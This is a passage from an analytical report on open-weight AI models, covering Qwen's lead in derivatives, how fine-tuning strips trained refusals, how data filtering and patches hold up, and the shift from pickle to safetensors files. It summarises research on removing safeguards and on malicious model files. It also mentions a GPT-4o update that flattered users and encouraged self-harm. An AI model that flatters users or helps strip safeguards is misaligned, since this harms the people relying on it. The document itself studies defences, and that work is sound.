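Qwen's share was only 1 per cent in January 2024, and it jumped briefly that June, mostly because of spam. Llama's best month came eight months after Mistral's. By May 2025, nine months after Llama's best month, Qwen's share had settled at 40 per cent or more, and Qwen has kept its lead for the 19 months since.

BGP dates from 1989, so it is about 23 times as old as Qwen's lead. The comparison is a little unfair, because hardly anyone was building on open models of this kind before 2023, so no family could have led for much longer than Qwen has. BGP also went through four versions in its first five years. It is more telling that Mistral and Llama each had over 40 per cent of new derivatives and soon lost the lead, while no rival has ever displaced BGP. Google, Meta and OpenAI lost an earlier lead too. According to Longpre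 and colleagues, they together had 40 to 60 per cent of downloads of all kinds of open model before late 2022, but only a marginal share by 2025.

Qwen was still ahead in later figures. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times Llama's total, and 180 to 210 new ones a day. By the end of November the count had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the site's figures. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, a discrepancy that TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out, though Hugging Face counts only what people upload to its own site.

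Qwen's lead is narrower on some measures. About 70 per cent of the Qwen derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*, a table published on Hugging Face, are adapters, small files of extra weights that people load alongside an unchanged base model. The same table lists more full fine-tunes for Google than for Qwen, 32,433 against 28,908, though Google's count includes older models that classify text rather than write it. DeepSeek had 47 per cent of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked for language models with 250 billion weights or more.

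Counting derivatives also gives a model downloaded by ten people the same weight as one downloaded by ten million. On Hugging Face, 1.5 per cent of models account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese report on the August figures, so most of the derivatives behind Qwen's 69 per cent probably have very few users.

### What it costs to change models

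A hospital that uses a Llama derivative for its discharge letters can switch to a Qwen one and still send the letters to the same doctors. Like an organisation replacing Telnet, it doesn't need anyone else to switch at the same time. A network that gave up BGP, by contrast, could no longer exchange routes with its neighbours.

The hospital can keep its training data when it switches, but it must pay to fine-tune the new model and check its letters for mistakes. If this costs £20,000 and the better model saves £10,000 a year, the switch pays for itself in two years, however many other hospitals switch. If a still better model comes out every eight months, the hospital may sensibly skip two or three because of the cost, as it might keep an old pump until it fails, without being locked in.

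People seem to switch from a model faster when they have built less on it. OpenRouter is a service that passes each request to whichever model the user names, so switching can be as easy as changing the name. Meta's share of the text handled there by the leading open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. A model that Xiaomi released in December 2025 had a 27.2 per cent share a month later. Lambert and Brand had figures for only the ten most used models each month, so some people may have kept using Meta's Llama models. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter a poor guide to overall use because its users and its selection of models are limited.

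Developers who fine-tune models moved more slowly. Llama's share of new derivatives took 18 months to fall from 44 to 11 per cent. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes switching harder, though the two groups may also want different things from a model.

A popular family still has some advantages that grow with use. Developers publish fine-tuning recipes and fixes for common problems, and employers can find people who know the models. Hugging Face's August report, as TNW quotes it, calls Qwen "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing what to fine-tune and run. Chip makers add to these advantages. Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 models on Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, many adapted to their own chips. According to 华尔街见闻, most American open models above 100 billion weights released in those months were versions of Chinese ones. New chips are therefore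 likely to run the popular families well from the start.

Other parts of this ecosystem tie people to a family less than one might expect. An adapter for one Qwen model will not normally work on the next generation, so its owner has to train a new one even to stay with Qwen. Longpre and colleagues also describe a growing number of intermediaries who compress and repackage other developers' models. Three of these intermediaries accounted for over 22 per cent of recent downloads. Intermediaries handle models from many developers, which makes it easier to try a rival family.

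Llama had the same kinds of advantage in August 2024 but lost its lead anyway. These advantages may be stronger now that more companies build on open models. In early 2026, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* said that overtaking Qwen that year "looks impossible overall", and nobody has done so. But Qwen has kept improving, so its long lead is not evidence that developers would stay with it if a better family appeared. Lambert and Brand note that even a small advantage in performance can produce a large lead in use, because people tend to choose the best open model. If so, most of them find switching fairly easy.

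A family's lead also depends on its developer continuing to release models, whereas a protocol like BGP needs no company to keep releasing it. Llama declined after its fourth generation was poorly received and Meta released few models afterward. Interconnects reports that people who fine-tune models have had few good options since then, partly because Qwen has withheld some of its base models. TNW adds that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models. Withholding models or restricting access to them could end Qwen's lead much faster than anyone could replace BGP.

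While the lead lasts, it makes some repairs easier. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, Qwen3 in April 2025 and Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Alibaba could add a new protection to the next generation without asking permission, and most new derivatives might include it within a year or so. Browser makers had similar power over the web, but they could also update or restrict what people were already using.

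### Copies that outlast the lead

Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives through the year to March 2026, despite few new releases. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an analysis by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, credited downloads of copies and derivatives to the original developer. It found that Meta's monthly downloads fell by 19 per cent in the year to September 2026, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million. Total downloads grew 2.8-fold in the same year, so Meta's share fell to 4.6 per cent. If these figures are roughly right, Llama lost its lead mainly because new users chose other models, while most of the existing demand remained.

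That demand may have causes other than lock-in. An old model may do its job well enough, and some companies will not use the obvious replacement. Willison, in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, quotes Lambert's view that people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models are Chinese. Llama may be the best choice for those companies.

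Older models are even more prominent when the count includes every kind of model. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of the August report, lists no model from 2026 among the 25 most downloaded. Thirteen of the 25 are dated 2022, but some may be older, because when Hugging Face began keeping records it assigned the date 2 March 2022 to every model uploaded before then. One of the most popular, a small model that helps search engines compare sentences, was downloaded by software 1.55 billion times in seven months.

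Many of these downloads involve no real use. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M whenever its developers test their code. To exclude such downloads, they count only those made within a year of a model's release. This better measures which new models people choose, but it also leaves out downloads by people who still rely on older models, so the resulting market shares cannot show how long models stay in use.

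The number of copies people run on their own machines is even harder to establish. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* says Qwen has overtaken Llama as the most widely deployed self-hosted model. Download counts cannot confirm this, for the reasons above. A scan for model servers that answer over the internet, like Censys' scan for Rockwell controllers, would give better evidence of how concentrated self-hosted models are in a few families. It would still miss servers behind a firewall and over-represent those left open by mistake.

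Even a developer who wanted to withdraw an old model would find copies of it in other people's accounts. According to The Stochastic Parrot, copies or derivatives uploaded by others accounted for 38 per cent of Qwen's downloads in September 2026 and 70 per cent of Mistral's. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models to one common format for personal computers. A corrected version from Alibaba would reach users of the other conversions only if somebody converted it and those users downloaded the result.

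These copies resemble the installed base of a protocol, but they do not hold back newer models in the same way. A network that has not adopted BGPsec deprives its neighbours of protection, and a browser that must open old sites has to keep accepting HTTP. One company's old copy of Llama does not stop another from using a safer model. The risk of accidental harm therefore falls as people switch to safer models. The risk of deliberate misuse may not, because a criminal can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, whatever everyone else is using. Old models may become less useful to criminals as newer ones improve, but that reduces the risk only if the newer ones are better protected.

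### What derivatives inherit

A flaw could also outlast the original model by passing to its derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, using the tags that record each model's parent. One IBM model had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct derivatives had descendants, so a flaw introduced by an early fine-tune can reach a large part of a tree.

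The study found that related models were more alike than models picked at random. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more similar to each other than either was to the parent, which is the opposite of what random changes would produce. Developers seem to make the same kinds of change repeatedly, such as reducing a multilingual model to one that lists only English.

Laufer and colleagues measured this resemblance mainly by comparing the models' descriptive tags, such as licence, language and task. They did not test how the models behaved. Their results are therefore good evidence about whether tags pass down a model family, but only weak evidence about whether flaws do.

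In about 15 per cent of 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models, the two had different licences, and the derivative's was usually less restrictive. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When a Gemma derivative had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has these restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Some people may also choose a familiar licence without reading the original one. In either case, a developer who relies on licence terms to prevent misuse cannot assume that later users will see them.

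A derivative's model card, the page that describes a model and its risks, is also about half as long as its parent's on average, and roughly 30 per cent of derivatives have cards that mention automatic generation. A warning on the original card may not reach someone who downloads a derivative.

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) provides more direct evidence about behaviour. It tested public derivatives of two small models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on 12,538 prompts. The derivatives did not reliably inherit the original's safety behaviour. One Llama derivative scored 14 points lower than Meta's own version on resisting harmful requests, and another scored 6 points higher.

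Han and Takahashi then computed a small correction from the original Llama model and added it to each of the derivatives without further training. It raised their safety scores by about 8.5 points on average, more than the 4.9 points they had lost. A correction from the original Qwen model also helped its derivatives, but with a sharper tradeoff between safety and usefulness. One correction could work on many derivatives only if they still had much in common internally with their base model. It is therefore plausible that they also share internal weaknesses, and that an attack developed on one would often work on others.

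The experiment did not test this directly. To do so, researchers would need to find a specific flaw in a base model, then look for it in a large random sample of derivatives and in unrelated models of similar size. If the flaw were much more common among the derivatives, inheritance would be the likely explanation. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models, including some that their developers had deliberately made less safe, so their sample cannot show how common shared flaws are.

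Some flaws may be hard to find even in the original model. Willison points out that, without a model's training data, nobody can rule out that it will insert hidden weaknesses into the code it writes. According to Longpre and colleagues, the share of downloads going to models with publicly available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Someone who fine-tunes a model without public training data cannot examine what shaped its weights, and the people who download the fine-tuned version usually get a shorter model card as well.

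## Which safety properties can be added after a model's weights are public

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. People outside the company found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old one, which it could do because GPT-4o ran on computers it controlled. That August it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which it could not take back. Casper and colleagues, who contrast the two cases, counted more than three million monthly downloads of the larger gpt-oss model from Hugging Face alone. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain the models to cause harm, and that it would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

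A hospital that runs gpt-oss can still add safeguards to its own copy, such as screening the model's answers, but it can't add them to anyone else's. Whether a safety property can be added after release therefore depends on where it is implemented and on whether the operator wants it.

### Four places for a safety property

| Where the property sits | Example | Can somebody add it after release? | Can a person with the weights remove it? |
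|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leaving out texts on dangerous viruses | No, the developer has to train a new model | Partly, with further training |
| Weights | A trained tendency to refuse | Yes, but only for people who install the new version or patch | Yes, usually with little effort |
| Software around the model | A filter on questions and answers | Yes, whoever runs the model can add it | Yes, by running the model without it |
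| The developer's control of access | Closing an abuser's account | No, existing copies are out of reach | A private copy never had it |

Software filters are the easiest safeguard to add after release. OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss model card that companies may have to build extra safeguards to match those around its hosted products, and Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish separate filter models that can help. As with SSH, an organisation can add a filter without waiting for anyone else, and the cost doesn't depend on how many other copies of gpt-oss exist. But the model works without a filter, so a busy developer may never add one, just as some water companies never turned on the passwords in their controllers.

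Filters cannot restrain someone who deliberately misuses a private copy of a model, so any protection against such misuse has to come from the weights and the training data and be in place before the download.

### How long trained safeguards last

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests in the last stages of training. Researchers have tried to make these safeguards resistant to tampering. Casper and colleagues report that papers proposing such methods often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers tested the methods, the best held for only several hundred training steps.

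Each step adjusts the weights once, usually using a batch of examples, so the number of steps is usually smaller than the number of examples. At 16 examples per batch, 500 steps would use 8,000 examples, within the lower part of the claimed range. But many methods failed within dozens of steps, and 50 steps would use only 800 examples. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

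Few developers publish tests of this kind. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular model family from each of the ten most-downloaded organisations that had released models in 2025. Six of the ten mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when somebody tampers with the model. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release or a way to trace copies. Developers may do these things without documenting them, and the survey dates from October 2025, so newer models may be better documented.

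OpenAI assumed that gpt-oss's refusals would fail and tested what an attacker would gain. It trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and its safety advisory group concluded that the resulting model was below the company's threshold for "High" capability in both. This is a more useful test of an open model than counting how often the original version refuses. But the conclusion depends on the training methods of 2025. If somebody finds a much better method, the conclusion may no longer hold, and OpenAI cannot recall the weights.

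### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A model cannot reveal information it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether keeping information out of a model's training lasts longer as a safeguard than teaching the model to refuse. The study trained several models from scratch, each with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights. Each was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the main difference was whether the text included material related to biological threats.

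The filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms taken from a collection of 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. About 91 per cent of documents contained too few of these terms to need a second look.
2. A small language model, trained on examples that experts and other models had labelled, read the remaining documents and decided which to exclude.

The second stage took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the main model. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that skipped this stage and removed every document the word search caught, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. Although much of the removed material was harmless, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

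The models' knowledge of biological threats was hard to measure because the standard test is multiple choice with four options, and always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

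Researchers then tried to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge by training them on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtering held up throughout, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid the main rival method. The Wikipedia result matters to honest users because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could otherwise remove a safeguard without noticing.

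Even so, 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data. The attack took roughly 17 hours on two chips, far less effort than training a new model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the attack is small in absolute terms and suggest that good data may be the real obstacle, since the collection they used, together with its companion tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument is reasonable for a lone amateur but weaker once one capable group has restored the model, because the group could upload it for everyone else to download.

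### When the missing information is in the prompt

A simpler way to defeat filtering is to supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Their filtered models did poorly on the questions alone but well when the prompt included the summary. Adding Circuit Breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented most of this improvement. No combination of defences they tested held up when they both retrained the model and supplied the text.

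How serious this is depends on what the user could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues reply that experts are better than novices at finding answers, and the same may be true of models, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge but has a search tool might still be less dangerous than one that has the knowledge. They knew of no test of this idea in large models. The question has become more important as more people connect models to search tools.

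Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behavior. Other researchers have removed insulting or harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas a willingness to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can come from almost any text. If so, a developer can leave out the details of a pathogen but still has to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and that training remains easy to undo.

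### Why one filter worked and another seemed not to

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, with much less apparent effect. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the company reused GPT-4o's filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The paper compares gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but it did about as well as its general ability would predict.

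Halving a dataset is a much weaker intervention than removing it, because a model can still learn a fact from the remaining copies. The comparison is also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, since gpt-oss and o4-mini are different models. Research on Evo 2, a model of DNA, similarly lacks an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Evo 2's developers left some viral genomes out of its training data, and other researchers later restored part of the missing ability with further training, but nobody can tell how much ability the filtering had removed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) takes the better approach of training protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering.

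Filtering training data is hard partly because dangerous passages can appear in harmless documents. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from sentences scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent fraction was about a 30th. The models filtered by token could still learn to refuse medical questions, so a model can recognise a subject it knows little about.

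That 7,000-fold difference describes the model's lack of medical knowledge on the day of release. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how long such a gap lasts, again with medicine. They counted how much medical text a filtered model had to be trained on before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. They also tried active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many million tokens were needed to catch up. "Unlearning" is a common method of suppressing knowledge after training, and they applied it to the model trained with filtered documents.

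| Weights in the model | Filtered documents | Filtered documents, then unlearning | Filtered tokens | Filtered documents with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training became much more effective as the models grew, while unlearning after training barely improved on the filter at any model size. This is direct evidence that when a protection is added matters. Suppression had little effect on general ability, though it made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

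Two million tokens is only about one part in 10,000 of the roughly 20 billion on which the largest model was trained. Filtering alone lasted for just 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million. The two studies used different models, subjects and tests, and the tests probably explain much of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, well before it can answer hard questions. Consistent with this, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models were still worse than the filtered ones at medical questions after catching up with them on prediction. A report that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" is therefore not very informative unless it also gives the amount of fine-tuning and the test used.

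Rathi and Radford also stress that removing a capability from a finished model is hard, which is another reason to act before release. But the best result so far would only delay a determined group.

### A patch for models already in use

Some repairs can still come later. Han and Takahashi call the correction that they added to derivatives of Llama and Qwen the Safety Direction Adapter. They compute it from how the original model internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Computing it takes a minute or two on one older chip. An organisation that wants to use a derivative would then:

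1. work out which family the model belongs to;
2. load the adapter for that family;
3. test the model with and without it;
4. decide whether to put the patched model into service.

One adapter works for a whole model family, so a family with thousands of derivatives takes less work per model to repair than an obscure one. Premise 2 implies the opposite. The owner of a derivative can also install the adapter without waiting for anyone else and remove it if it causes trouble.

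But the patch has drawbacks, and they were greater in the larger models. The table shows the average change across derivatives, in points out of 100. A negative number under "Accepts harmless requests" means the models refused more questions they should have answered.

| Family and size | Resists harmful requests | Resists misuse for hacking | Accepts harmless requests | General ability | Average |
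|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Three of the small Llama derivatives became worse overall, even though the group improved on average. Han and Takahashi recomputed the adapter for one of them with a different set of harmless prompts, which turned a loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. RESTA, a rival patch, achieved the same average gain on the small Llama models, with a smaller improvement in safety but fewer needless refusals.

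These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring. Three language models judged each of about 276,000 answers, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent. On the small models, relying on one judge instead of the majority could turn an apparent safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi treat the size of the changes as only a rough guide, and they did not test the patched models against attackers who adapt their prompts to get around the patch.

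Companies are likely to install the patch if they offer someone else's derivative to the public and would suffer if it misbehaved. A bank's compliance team might insist on it. Someone who chose a derivative because its maker had removed the refusals won't install it. Many other developers would accept a patch that came with the software but would never look for one. A company that runs models for others, or the makers of a popular program for loading them, could reach these developers by turning the patch on by default, much as Cloudflare turned on HTTPS for its customers. They would need better evidence first, because a default that makes a 27-billion-weight model refuse more harmless questions would annoy many people and lead them to switch it off.

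Han and Takahashi plan to release the adapters in stages, with a review for misuse, because the information in them could also help someone weaken a model's safeguards. Attackers can study a repair for an open model, whereas OpenAI could repair GPT-4o without publishing anything.

### Watermarks and family trees

Investigators could use a watermark, a hidden signal that a detector can find, to tell whether a particular model wrote a text or whether a model offered for download comes from a family with a known flaw. The simplest kind is added by the program that turns the model's calculations into text, so a user can avoid it by running a different program. A more durable kind is built into the weights.

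Developers have to put watermarks in the weights before release, because a later version cannot mark copies that people already have. Even then, the watermarks may not last. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which common changes, including fine-tuning, merging and compression to run on a smaller computer, made watermarks in models' text undetectable. Some marks that identify the model itself are more robust, but no standard test covers the sequences of changes that models go through in practice.

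The developer also has to start documenting the model's training early. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a developer prove that it excluded certain data without revealing the other data it used. Casper and colleagues consider these methods impractical for models with billions of weights because they currently require too much computation.

Tracing a derivative to its parent, however, requires no preparation by the developer. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) work out which of two related models came first by comparing both with a third member of the family. Their method treats each model's weights as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, but two dimensions are enough to show the idea. Suppose a parent is at a crossroads, with one derivative a mile east of it and another a mile north. From the parent, the directions to the two derivatives are 90 degrees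 apart. From the eastern derivative, the parent is due west and the other derivative is north-west, only 45 degrees apart. The model from which the other two lie in the most different directions is therefore probably the parent.

This works because developers who fine-tune a model for different purposes usually move its weights in nearly unrelated directions. The angles could be misleading if two derivatives changed in very similar ways. Li and colleagues tried the method on 176 models from 16 families and identified the parent in 95.3 per cent of parent-and-child pairs. A variant of the method found the original model in all 16 families. They checked the results against the family trees that uploaders had declared on Hugging Face, so false declarations would affect the score.

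The method needs the model's weights and a prior guess about its family, so it cannot identify the source of a suspicious email. This kind of tracing also still has trouble with models that blend several parents or learned by imitating another model's answers, and with people who deliberately hide a model's origin. But a bank could use it today to choose the right safety patch for an honestly made derivative. Provenance is therefore partly an exception to premise 4, because investigators can often recover a model's ancestry after release, whereas a mark that identifies the model's text must be added before release.

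### What would be lost by keeping weights closed

Most of the evidence in this section exists because researchers had access to model weights. Han and Takahashi could audit other people's derivatives without asking permission, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so others could look for weaknesses. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available. With a hosted model, outsiders can test only what the company lets them access. But open weights do not guarantee this freedom, because some major developers offer no legal protection for good-faith safety testing or even forbid parts of it.

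Open models also help people whose needs hosted services don't meet. A clinic that is not allowed to send patient records abroad can run a model on its own computer, and OpenAI's model card suggests that open models could be especially important in global health, where money and privacy are constraints. There is also a political argument that if a handful of companies host all the capable models, they decide what everyone else may do with them.

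Data filtering complicates that argument because it gives the developer lasting control. *Position* (2026), a paper on how safety methods could serve censors, warns that the same filters can remove historical events or viewpoints. A user can often bypass a refusal to discuss a massacre, but restoring knowledge of it takes suitable text and further training. As filtering becomes more durable, it matters more that developers disclose what they removed. Casper and colleagues found that model documentation often omits how much data the developer filtered.

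Defenders of open release often ask how much a new model adds to what people can already download. OpenAI made this comparison for gpt-oss and found that at least one existing open model came close to the specially trained version on most of its biology tests. The comparison is fair for a single release but flawed as a general policy. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, yet the total increase after ten such releases may be large.

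In a staged release, the developer gives access to a limited group first, watches for problems and publishes the weights later. This keeps many of the benefits of open release while leaving time for repairs. If OpenAI had planned to publish GPT-4o's weights, a few weeks of hosted use would have exposed the model's flattery while OpenAI could still correct it. A developer that expects people to use the weights for years loses little by waiting.

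### What the EU's AI Act asks of open developers

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with fewer for open models than for closed ones. Developers normally have to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the model's weights and basic information about its design and use.

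The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not explicitly require tamper resistance, but these duties could include it, because a serious test of an open model has to consider what people will do to its weights.

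The threshold may exclude models that matter. According to OpenAI's model card, the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of chip time to train. At the chips' full speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, at the usual 16-bit precision, training would have taken at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the presumption probably does not apply. Yet OpenAI thought the model capable enough to justify an elaborate test of what attackers could do with it.

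The duties for general-purpose models mostly don't apply to fine-tuning. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Almost no derivative on Hugging Face comes near that. The rule spares small developers much paperwork, but it leaves the duties mainly with the original developer, who can no longer change the copies.

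The Act also allows the Commission to ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer could do this within hours for a hosted model, but with an open one, deleting its own files and asking Hugging Face to remove other people's uploads would only make the model harder for newcomers to find.

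## File formats and agent protocols: the standards that surround the models

A company that replaces Llama with Qwen can usually keep much of the software around the model. The new weights probably come in the same file format, the same program loads them, and the same protocol connects the model to the company's email and databases. This shared software outlasts any one model family. It also has to work with models from many makers, so it may resemble the old internet protocols more closely than the models do.

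### Model files that could run code

Developers once shared most open models in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. A program opens one roughly as follows.

1. It reads an instruction that names a Python function.
2. It fetches that function and runs it on values stored in the file.
3. It continues until it has rebuilt the whole model.

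The format doesn't limit which functions a file may call. These functions normally rebuild tables of weights, but in a malicious file they can do anything the user could do, such as copying passwords and sending them to a stranger. Because the format allows this, the problem is a missing safety property rather than a bug in one maker's software.

Public warnings about pickle go back to 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Developers used it for models anyway, because it could save almost any Python object and because PyTorch, the main software for building models, relied on it. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that security specialists knew about the weakness but many people who worked with models did not. Attackers also knew about it, and researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole login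 details or gave somebody remote control of the user's computer.

### A format with nothing to run

Hugging Face released a replacement called safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading program only has to read numbers, so the file cannot make it run a function. This protects the computer that opens the file but does not address any harmful tendency in the weights.

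Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI first paid for an outside audit of safetensors, which found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. It found some vague passages in the specification and some missing checks, which the developers fixed. Hugging Face then planned to install safetensors automatically with Transformers, its library for using models, and to wait a few months before making it the library's default format for saving files, so that enough people would be able to open them.

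Hugging Face could solve much of the coordination problem by itself because its library both saved and opened the files. Users also benefited directly from switching, since EleutherAI reported that safetensors files loaded about 100 times faster on a CPU.

PyTorch took longer to change its default. From late 2022 it offered a restricted loader, which lets a pickle file call only functions on an approved list, but users had to select it. The restricted loader became the default in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025). *BC-Breaking Change* (mikaylagawarecki) explained that PyTorch had warned users since version 2.4, and cited a recent incident in which a ByteDance intern had attacked the company's training runs through model files. Some old files no longer open unless users approve further functions one at a time or turn the restriction off.

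Three studies give very different figures for how common pickle still is, each for a different set of models. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate for the whole open-model ecosystem in 2023. Kellas and colleagues counted Hugging Face repositories (the folders that store a model's files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers similarly popular repositories, but only those created in the latest year.

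| Date | What was counted | Share with pickle files | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open models | 80% | Estimate cited in *PickleFuzzer* |
| March 2025 | Popular repositories of any age | 44.9% | Kellas and colleagues |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | New popular repositories | 9.3% | Qin and colleagues |

The first figure is the least certain, because other estimates from before 2025 ranged from 41 to 55 per cent. The other two probably differ mainly because of the age of the repositories. Most publishers of popular new models now avoid pickle, but many older repositories still contain it.

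This took less than four years from the release of safetensors, whereas HTTPS was a minority choice for two decades. Pickle had a large installed base, so its decline is good evidence against the simplest version of premise 2. The retrofit was easy because a publisher could convert a file alone and keep the old version available for people with older software.

### What remains, and what Hugging Face could do about it

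In March 2025, repositories with pickle files still had 2.1 billion downloads a month. About 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also had a safetensors copy, so many of those users may have opened the safe version. The other 400 million or so were from repositories without a safetensors copy. Even among the newer repositories, Qin and colleagues found pickle models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

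PyTorch's restricted loader cannot open some of these files. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 of them (15.4 per cent) had at least one model that needed a function outside the approved list. One of these models, which picks out names in English text, had over a million downloads. The library that loads it, flair, turns the restriction off for every user. The restricted loader also had a bug that, according to a report published by Debian, a Linux distribution, could let a malicious file corrupt the computer's memory and perhaps run code. PyTorch fixed the bug in version 2.10.0 without changing the file format.

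Hugging Face scans pickle files and shows warnings on its site, but the warnings are not very reliable. Qin and colleagues ran PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177 of them, including all 21 files in the study that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. People who see this many false alarms may ignore a real one. Qin and colleagues' scanner wrongly flagged only 0.7 per cent of harmless files in their own benchmark and caught all 92 malicious ones, though attackers have had little time so far to look for ways around it.

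Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, which makes it a gatekeeper for model files much as Google is for email. Its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on the site, but the site still accepts pickle. Hugging Face could refuse new pickle files and keep the old ones because it knows when each file was uploaded, whereas browser makers cannot tell how old an unencrypted site is. This rule would inconvenience developers whose models don't fit the safer format, and some would move their files elsewhere.

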